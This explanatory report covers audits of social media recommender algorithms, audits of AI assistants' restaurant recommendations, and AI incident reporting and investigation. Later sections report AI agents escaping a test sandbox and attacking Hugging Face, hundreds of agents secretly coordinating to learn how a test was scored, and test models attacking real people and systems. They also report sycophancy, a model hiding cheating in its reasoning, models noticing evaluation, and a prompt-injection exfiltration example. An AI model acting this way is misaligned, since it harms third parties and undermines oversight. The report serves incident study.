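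Most sock-puppet audits record results by scraping, which means using software to copy what a page displays. Scraping public pages alone shows what is available, not what any particular person sees. Some platforms also offer researchers an official interface for requesting data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what artificial accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what these interfaces returned. The accounts browsed TikTok from July to November 2024, but the researchers queried the interfaces only from March to June 2025, so posts that had disappeared in the meantime counted as missing. Such delays are a particular problem for studies of harmful content, because moderators may have deleted the posts that researchers want to count.

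In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what they saw, either by downloading their history from the platform or by installing a browser extension that records their feed. The users' behaviour is genuine, but researchers can't control it. If a volunteer sees many angry posts, it may be because the algorithm favoured them or because the volunteer follows angry people.

A platform can also run a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which users get the algorithm. The two groups then have similar tastes on average, so a difference between their feeds comes from the algorithm.

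| Design | Whose behaviour | Does it separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Scripts or AI agents | Yes, for the accounts tested, if they behave identically and differ in one respect |
| Scraping alone | Nobody's | No |
| Donated data | Real users | No, unless the researchers add a comparison feed, and then only partly |
| Randomised experiment | Real users | Yes on average, apart from the influence that users have on one another |

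*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses sock-puppet accounts to separate the effect of a user's choices from the effect of recommendations. Four automated accounts first watch the same sequence of videos, so YouTube has the same viewing history for each. In the second half, one account continues to behave like a real user while the other three pick videos by fixed rules. Comparing what each account sees and watches with the others shows how large each effect is.

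### Twitter's experiment on its own users

The largest study of this kind was done inside Twitter. When the company introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured the reach of posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

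In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The difference was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified the far left and far right less than moderate parties, which contradicts the common belief that the algorithm favoured extremists.

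The algorithm favoured the right when the researchers measured each party's combined reach, but they found no link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians. Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of each of a party's two politicians from 100 people to 200, an individual amplification of 100%. If both reached the same 100 people before and now reach separate audiences, the party's reach has risen from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If they had separate audiences before and now share one, the party's reach is still 200, so its amplification is 0%.

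Even this experiment didn't fully isolate the algorithm. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared. This made the two groups more alike, so the study probably understated the effect. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed during the experiment. Most importantly, only Twitter could have run it. Several of the researchers worked for the company and another was a paid consultant. Outsiders who want to know how X ranks posts today have to use other methods, such as reading its published code or testing the feed themselves.

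### Feeds from real users

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid them. At the same moment, the researchers requested the latest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about the first ten posts from each feed, in random order.

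The algorithm's selection was more emotional than the chronological feed and more hostile to people on the other side of politics, and it made participants feel worse about that side. Comparing the two feeds accounts for participants' choice of whom to follow, but Milli and colleagues point out that participants' preferences could still explain the difference. Someone might follow a columnist but want only her angriest posts, and have no way to request that by following her. The researchers therefore also asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen, so their stated wishes can't explain why it chose them.

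In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to examine which accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed. Because most participants leaned left, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents, while news organisations such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost the most.

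The researchers then examined whether the characteristics of 2,667 accounts could explain the results. Right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones after the researchers accounted for how often an account posted agitating content, whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts, and whether it was verified. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behavior and whom they were close to, not because of their politics.

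That conclusion depends on the question. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts and 28 of the left-leaning ones; if politics made no difference, the expected numbers would be about 48 and 55. If his attention is one reason right-leaning accounts rise, a model that adjusts for it leaves out part of their advantage. The adjusted figures help show whether the software responds to an account's politics as such, but users who want to know whether the platform shows them more right-leaning accounts need the unadjusted ones.

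### The order of comments on TikTok

People who watch the same video can still see different comments first. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, tested whether a user's politics affects the order. In a pilot, TikTok hardly responded to accounts that watched partisan videos passively. The researchers then had ten accounts search for left-leaning channels such as MSNBC and ten search for right-leaning ones such as Fox News. Each account watched 50 videos a day for three days.

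Before looking at any comments, Yan and Wu checked whether TikTok had detected each account's political leaning. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, some after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% left. The results for these 17 accounts therefore describe users whose politics TikTok has already recognised. Yan and Wu added five new accounts with no history and used all 22 to collect comments on 65 videos about the 2024 US election.

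Two left-leaning accounts may also see different comments, so a difference between a left-leaning and a right-leaning account proves little by itself. For each video, Yan and Wu ranked all the pairs of accounts by how much their lists differed. They then calculated

R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. R is close to 0 if accounts with opposite politics differ no more than accounts with the same politics, and it is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group.

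The accounts saw almost the same comments. The average Jaccard distance between their top ten comments was below 0.08 for every video. The order varied more, with R close to 0 for the typical video but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differed most on videos where one political side dominated the comments.

It is less clear that TikTok shows people comments they agree with. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had reasonable numbers of comments from both sides, and all five came from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top. The results for left-leaning comments were mixed, and at one position on one video the right-leaning accounts saw more of them. Yan and Wu ran 100 tests (ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment). About five would look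 significant by chance at the usual threshold, so a few significant positions are weak evidence. They call this part of the study exploratory. The study may also understate how much TikTok personalises comments for active users, because its accounts never liked or followed anything and the videos were months old.

### YouTube recommendations after reading the news

Most audits of YouTube change only what an account does on YouTube. Google also collects data from other websites that use its services, and its privacy policy allows it to use these data for recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested whether reading news elsewhere changes what YouTube recommends.

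Each of the researchers' 100 sock puppets started with a clean browser and watched one sports video, because YouTube's homepage offers no recommendations until a user has watched something. The researchers recorded the homepage as a baseline. The sock puppets then visited 20 articles, accepted cookies where a site asked, stayed for up to a minute on each page and returned to YouTube. They repeated this on five consecutive days. Some groups read news from outlets with a particular political leaning, one read articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had labelled as misinformation, and a control group read nothing. The researchers ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it.

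To measure misinformation, the researchers converted the titles and transcripts of about 51,000 recommended videos into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and compared these with false claims from PolitiFact. Average similarity to the false claims rose by 0.0134 after the sock puppets read the articles when tracking was allowed, but did not rise when it was blocked.

The contrast between the browsers suggests that tracking matters, but the evidence is preliminary. The increase is tiny on a similarity scale that runs from −1 to 1, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Similarity to a false claim is also a poor measure of harm, because a video debunking the claim would use much of the same language. Chouaki and colleagues have not yet labeled the videos' political slant, so the study cannot show whether reading partisan news makes YouTube's recommendations more partisan.

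### Whether artificial accounts behave like people

The main objection to sock puppets is that recommendations depend on what users do, and artificial accounts do not behave like real users. Efstratiou and colleagues call this a common criticism, and report that former Twitter employees are among those who consider algorithmic effects deceptively hard to measure for this reason. An account that watches 50 partisan videos a day and nothing else may get a feed that no real person has ever seen. The platform can then argue that the researchers created the result themselves.

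Morosini and colleagues used more realistic accounts. They created 14 characters from US census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 accounts for each. They used the language model GPT-4o to choose, in character, whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts browsed X for 24 days from election day in November 2024, splitting their time between the two feeds, and the researchers recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

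The For You feed amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts, but not left-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning characters, and showed right-leaning characters fewer left-leaning posts than the Following feed did.

The researchers also argue that artificial behaviour makes it easier to tell whether X responds to a user's age or to their behaviour, because real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds usually behave differently. Morosini and colleagues kept each character's behaviour the same and changed only the birth date, name or location that X could see. On average, these changes had almost no effect. For individual characters, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them are real.

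This reply works well for the comparisons of age, gender and location. If GPT-4o imitates conservatives badly, it does so in the same way at every age, so the error largely cancels out. The reply works less well for amplification. If GPT-4o likes angry posts more often than real conservatives do, For You will show more of them, while the chronological feed will change much less. The instructions also told the accounts to engage with at least one post in every five, which makes them more active than many readers.

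The best answer to the objection is therefore that studies of real people agree. Milli and colleagues found more hostile content in real users' algorithmic feeds, and Efstratiou and colleagues found more right-leaning accounts there. The studies cover different periods and use different measures, but errors in how GPT-4o imitated users can't explain results from people using their own accounts.

### How a naming error created a finding

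AI assistants make exposure more unequal than a search engine does, because their answers are short and have no second page of results. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for recommendations. The 96 questions came from imaginary customers, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker looking for good wifi. In 2,208 answers over seven days, the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues, including 72.6% of those with at least 50 Google ratings. An audit that recorded only the recommended names could not have produced these figures, because it would have lacked the total number of venues.

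Pitenin then looked for characteristics that recommended venues shared, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. Venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended, after adjustment for other characteristics. A higher star rating made no detectable difference to whether an assistant mentioned a venue, but it slightly raised the odds that a mentioned venue came first.

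Part of the study tested whether a listing in Foursquare's open database of places helps a venue. An early analysis suggested that it did, with a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.70. Pitenin then found that the software matching names in the answers to venues on the list made mistakes, and made more of them for venues that were not on Foursquare. After he corrected the matching, the odds ratio was 0.84.

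Suppose, for example, that 100 venues are on Foursquare and 100 are not, and that the assistants recommend 20 from each group, so the true odds ratio is 1. The auditor's software fails to recognise one of the 20 recommended venues on Foursquare and eight of the 20 others, perhaps because an assistant shortened their names. The auditor therefore counts 19 recommended venues on Foursquare and 12 others, and calculates an odds ratio of (19/81) / (12/88), or 1.72, entirely because of the software's errors.

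The corrected figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.13, which includes 1, so the study did not find that a Foursquare listing helps or hurts a venue. The data on opening hours had a similar problem to the matching. Venues with listed hours seemed to have only 0.54 times the odds of a recommendation. But Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list after the assistants named them, and his method of looking them up did not collect opening hours, so venues already known to be recommended appeared to have none.

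Answers also varied a great deal. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same assistant, the share of venues named in either answer that appeared in both averaged from 22% for Claude to 45% for Gemini. Answers two weeks apart differed about as much as answers from the same week, so most of the variation was random rather than caused by changes to the systems. He tested the assistants through their developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that tourists use.

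Norly, which funded and conducted the study, sells AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels. Pitenin published his hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection, and the null result on Foursquare was not what the study was designed to find. His advice that businesses measure their visibility repeatedly, with several assistants and different wordings, benefits Norly, which sells such measurements, but it also follows from the data, because a restaurant that asks one assistant once could get a different answer a minute later.

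## Collecting reports of things that went wrong

Safety investigators look for patterns and causes in incident reports, which cover near misses as well as actual harm. These reports include failures nobody thought to test for, whereas researchers who run artificial accounts or send out invented résumés decide in advance what to look for.

Tests before release cannot replace incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can check for the failures they anticipate, but real users and attackers do things the testers did not think of. Rare failures are also hard to catch in a test of any practical size. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 3,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure at all. If the public has a million conversations a day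 with the chatbot, about 100 of them will include dangerous advice.

AI systems can surprise their own developers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI wrote afterwards that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

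Aviation, nuclear power and medicine became safer partly by learning from incident reports. Aviation investigators examine the crew's errors, but also their working conditions, their supervision and the airline's organisation. Mature industries also study near misses, which can reveal a fault before anybody dies. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

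One report of a failure can help people at other organisations. Suppose an update to the résumé parser in the hospital's hiring tool makes it drop nursing licences issued abroad. A rejected nurse who knows she is qualified might complain. If the hospital passes her complaint to the software firm, the firm can fix the parser for every customer.

### Databases built from the news

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mostly on journalism. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, including the AI Incident Database, which accepts any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. Contributors submit mainly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. The database held 1,460 incidents when the researchers checked, and 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions.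 Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These counts include duplicates because the monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a report of a death and a story about the resulting lawsuit two years later may become two incidents.

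Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about general trends, they were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Readers may treat such collections as stronger evidence than they are. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

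### What companies must report

Legal reporting duties can cover incidents that no journalist hears about. The table compares the main ones in Europe and the United States. The general-purpose AI code is a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and the reporting commitments in the table apply to the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises those developers.

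| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to publish the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority | None |
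| General-purpose AI code | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office | None |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | New York State | None |

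Sidhu and colleagues set out the triggers and deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53, and The Paypers, a business news site, reported New York's 72-hour deadline in November 2026. A critical safety incident can take four forms. The first three are tampering with or stealing a model's parameters in a way that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Only the fourth can require a report before anyone is hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

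The required contents of incident reports also vary. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the American laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The European code calls for a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and an analysis of root causes. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A regulator could begin an investigation with the European report, but would have to request almost all the necessary information after receiving the American one.

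The timetable for Europe's high-risk systems is less settled. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has a start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned a final version for August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has adopted one.

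The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents interprets "indirectly" caused harm broadly. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider may have to report when a person acts on a system's faulty output and causes harm, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming one system and one event, since harm can build up as several systems interact.

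Most countries have no comparable duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 records on incident reporting in jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. In 78 of those records, the absence of a rule was confirmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covers had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

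### A break-in that may not have been reportable

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack. It had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape, then attacked Hugging Face.

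Arnold and Llerena doubt that the American laws would require a company to report such an event. Nobody had been injured, so the only possible trigger was deception of the developer, which has three conditions. On the first, the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The second, that the test was not designed to elicit this behaviour, was probably met, because OpenAI had not planned an attack on a real company. The third, a materially higher catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the financial damage was limited. A company must therefore settle such questions before it knows whether it has to report, but regulators would need the report to answer them.

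*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but the relevant duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches and a fifteen-day deadline for serious harm, but no clear deadline for unintended behaviour that causes no demonstrable harm.

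Waiting for proof of harm is hardest to justify when the developer cannot see the harm. If a chatbot helps someone plan a biological weapon, its developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn what the user did next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recommends escalating such cases before any harm occurs if severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

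Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. These broader criteria would produce more reports, including trivial ones, and a small agency could struggle to read them all. But a short notice takes a company little effort, and regulators could ask for details only where they need them. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems do not suffer for finding them.

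European officials have had to ask model developers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. According to Uuk's summary, the questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not have complete reports.

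*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. One likely dispute is how far the Act's research exemption covers attacks that happened during internal tests.

### How 1,000 harms become 18 records

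Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. They do not estimate how many harms pass each filter, so the rates below are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Left from 1,000 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is detectable and someone notices it | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 0.5 | 250 |
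| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 0.6 | 150 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.3 | 45 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.8 | 18 |

If journalists and victims become more willing to talk and the disclosure rate doubles to 0.6, the database will contain 36 records. It will also contain 36 if disclosure stays the same but the number of harms doubles to 2,000. Somebody who sees only the database can't tell which happened.

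A rise in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that AI has become more dangerous. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. A famous lawsuit or a few more active contributors could account for some of that 55% increase. A new reporting law will also increase the number of reports an agency receives.

Comparisons between types of harm are less reliable still, because the effects of the filters multiply. If each of the six filters lets through 90% of cases of one kind of harm, about 531 out of 1,000 will reach the database. If each lets through half the cases of another kind, only about 16 will. Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to favour sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers, such as a shocking chatbot answer that spreads online. It is likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises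 certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country. Bias in a hiring tool may not get past the first filter, because few rejected applicants notice it.

A single well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure happens. A count of incidents can give a minimum number of cases, once researchers have removed duplicates and checked that the allegations are true. It can also show a trend if the filters that determine which incidents get recorded stay the same from year to year. An empty category proves very little, because the harm may be absent or may have gone unrecorded.

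### Why a rate needs a denominator

Even a complete count would not show whether a system had become more dangerous, because more people might be using it. To find out, researchers divide the number of harms by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, which they call exposure:

harm rate = harms / exposure

Mengesha and colleagues tried this for Americans who discuss suicidal thoughts or self-harm with chatbots. They measured exposure as the number of these conversations, and harm as the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers used OpenAI's other figures to estimate that its default models gave undesired answers in about 60% of difficult conversations until July 2025, and in about 8% from October.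 They then applied these shares to estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot each month.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, while the rate nearly halved. A health service needs the number to plan for the people affected, while a regulator needs the rate to judge whether safeguards have improved.

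These estimates are fragile because they extend OpenAI's measurements to its competitors, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond worse. They also apply the 0.15% figure to both years, so estimated exposure tripled only because the estimated number of users did. After allowing for uncertainty, the model gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while the rate was falling, and about a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trends were too unclear to classify.

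For some harms, the only available measure of exposure is very indirect. In a study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars users had given eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Someone can star a project without running it, or make thousands of fake videos without starring anything.

### Crashes and miles

Incident rates are easier to calculate for automated vehicles because their use is much better recorded. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check whether news-based records follow the same pattern as mandatory ones.

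Monthly counts of automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database barely track the state's collision records. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means that one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in news coverage did not produce a statistically significant relationship. The researchers also used each set of records separately to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The paper lists 85 months of comparison, but its stated dates span only 74, so its exact figures need some caution. That discrepancy alone would be unlikely to explain the weak match.

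The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly level between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect wider use rather than greater danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate.

Mileage has grown quickly since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. At a constant crash rate, its cars would have had about as many crashes in those seven months as in all the years before. A headline that Waymo's crashes had doubled would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the cars had become less safe.

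Even 200 million miles without a death wouldn't prove that self-driving cars were less deadly than human drivers, though it would be encouraging. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. An equally safe fleet would cause two deaths on average over 200 million miles, but it would have about a 14% chance of causing none.

Injuries and minor collisions are more common than deaths, so they can reveal a difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers sooner, but they are harder to compare fairly. A self-driving car company that must report every scrape will look worse than human drivers, who often don't report theirs, while one that avoids snow and fast roads will look better than drivers who use them. A federal order requires crash reports from across the country but not the miles driven, so anyone calculating a national crash rate depends on the companies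 for the mileage.

Researchers also have to decide which vehicles to include. Abraham and colleagues excluded Tesla incidents from part of their analysis because a human was supervising the car. This makes sense for a study of driverless cars, but those incidents would be the most important cases in a study of drivers relying too much on software.

The same researchers suggest that experts could make up for missing mileage data by using their knowledge of the industry to interpret news reports. They reason that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so incidents rise mainly because the cars drive further. That assumption could hide the safety problems a monitor needs to find. If a software update made the cars more dangerous, experts would attribute the extra incidents to more driving until somebody obtained the mileage.

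### From an incident to its cause

Rates show whether failures are becoming more common, but fixing a system requires knowing why a particular failure happened. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of their failures into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

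Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor. Treating the page's text as a command is a cognitive error by the agent. The developer could add a filter, and the company using the agent could block the page.

Investigators need three kinds of evidence to choose between explanations of an incident. Activity logs record what the AI agent received and did, including the reasoning it wrote down. System documentation and access let investigators examine how the agent was built. Information about its tools shows what the agent could reach and whether the tools worked. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this evidence, because companies submit details voluntarily and some are sensitive.

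Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning led it to hide the behaviour. A reasoning log that contains no stated bad intention is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

Investigating even a simple complaint about the hospital's tool would require good records. To explain why the tool rejected the nurse with the foreign licence, an investigator would need her original résumé, the parser's version of it, the exact language model used, the instructions the model received, the score it gave and what the recruiter then did. If the software firm had kept only the score, nobody could tell whether the parser, the model or the recruiter was at fault.

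The Hugging Face break-in shows what an outside investigation can add. According to Arnold and Llerena's summary, the first public accounts said that OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform to steal the answers to their test. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

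The difference affects the remedy, because protecting the answers would not stop agents that are trying to find out how they will be marked. A safeguard designed for a single agent could also fail against hundreds that share information. METR is less certain about the motive than about its account of the attack, because it has to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did. One investigation also cannot establish how often agents behave this way in other companies' tests.

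Investigators can test an explanation directly by replaying the incident. They put the same model back into the same situation, change one detail, and run it many times. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the detail probably mattered.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used this method after its own incident. In July 2026 it recorded nineteen unauthorized actions against real systems and people during ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Although the number of runs is known, the count can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use, because the institute had switched off safeguards against hacking.

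Replays that the institute published in October count against the explanation that the model simply did not realise its target was real. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When the institute asked it separately, the model also often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results don't establish what caused the original attack.

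Newer versions of the model attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Replays also require the original model. If its developer has withdrawn it, investigators can only test a successor, which may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the incident.

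## Studying the people and institutions around the system

An investigator who traces a nurse's rejection to a faulty parser has explained one failure. Social scientists would also ask why the hospital screens nurses with software, how recruiters are told to use the scores, and whether a rejected nurse can get the decision reviewed. In their view, harm usually comes from a policy that an organisation carries out with a tool. An audit should therefore cover the policy, the staff who apply it and the people it affects, as well as the software.

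This sociotechnical view is older than AI. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) trace the term to British researchers who advised a coal-mine owner after the Second World War. The owner had bought large machines that should have raised output per worker. But the machines broke up the miners' small, stable teams, which had been paid by weight, and the unhappy miners slowed down, cancelling the gains. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single system.

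Chen and Metcalf suggest that policymakers ask what surrounds an AI system, what problem it can actually solve, and who has power over whom. To illustrate the first question, they describe Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff spot sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Its designers had planned around doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using it and interpreting its results. A test of the model's accuracy could not have revealed that the hospital needed to train the nurses and technicians.

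On the second question, they discuss an app that US law requires for home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The app tracks the aides' location and makes them log their tasks, which was supposed to reduce fraud and wasted time. But much care work does not divide into tasks, and aides felt burdened and watched. On the third, they point to workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for low pay so that an OpenAI chatbot would produce less toxic text. An auditor who tested only the chatbot's answers would have recorded an improvement and missed the conditions of the workers behind it.

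These examples help show auditors where to look. They don't show how often the people and institutions around a system matter more than the software, because Chen and Metcalf picked them to illustrate the point. Sometimes the software is at fault. For example, a parser that drops foreign nursing licences will reject good nurses at any hospital. Chen and Metcalf accept this and present their approach as an addition to technical testing.

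### Whether an algorithm can be fair

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system: the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. The usual fairness measures describe the statistics of an algorithm, which is only one part of that system. Calling an algorithm fair may therefore be a category error, which means applying a property to the wrong kind of thing.

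He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in the COMPAS recidivism score. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

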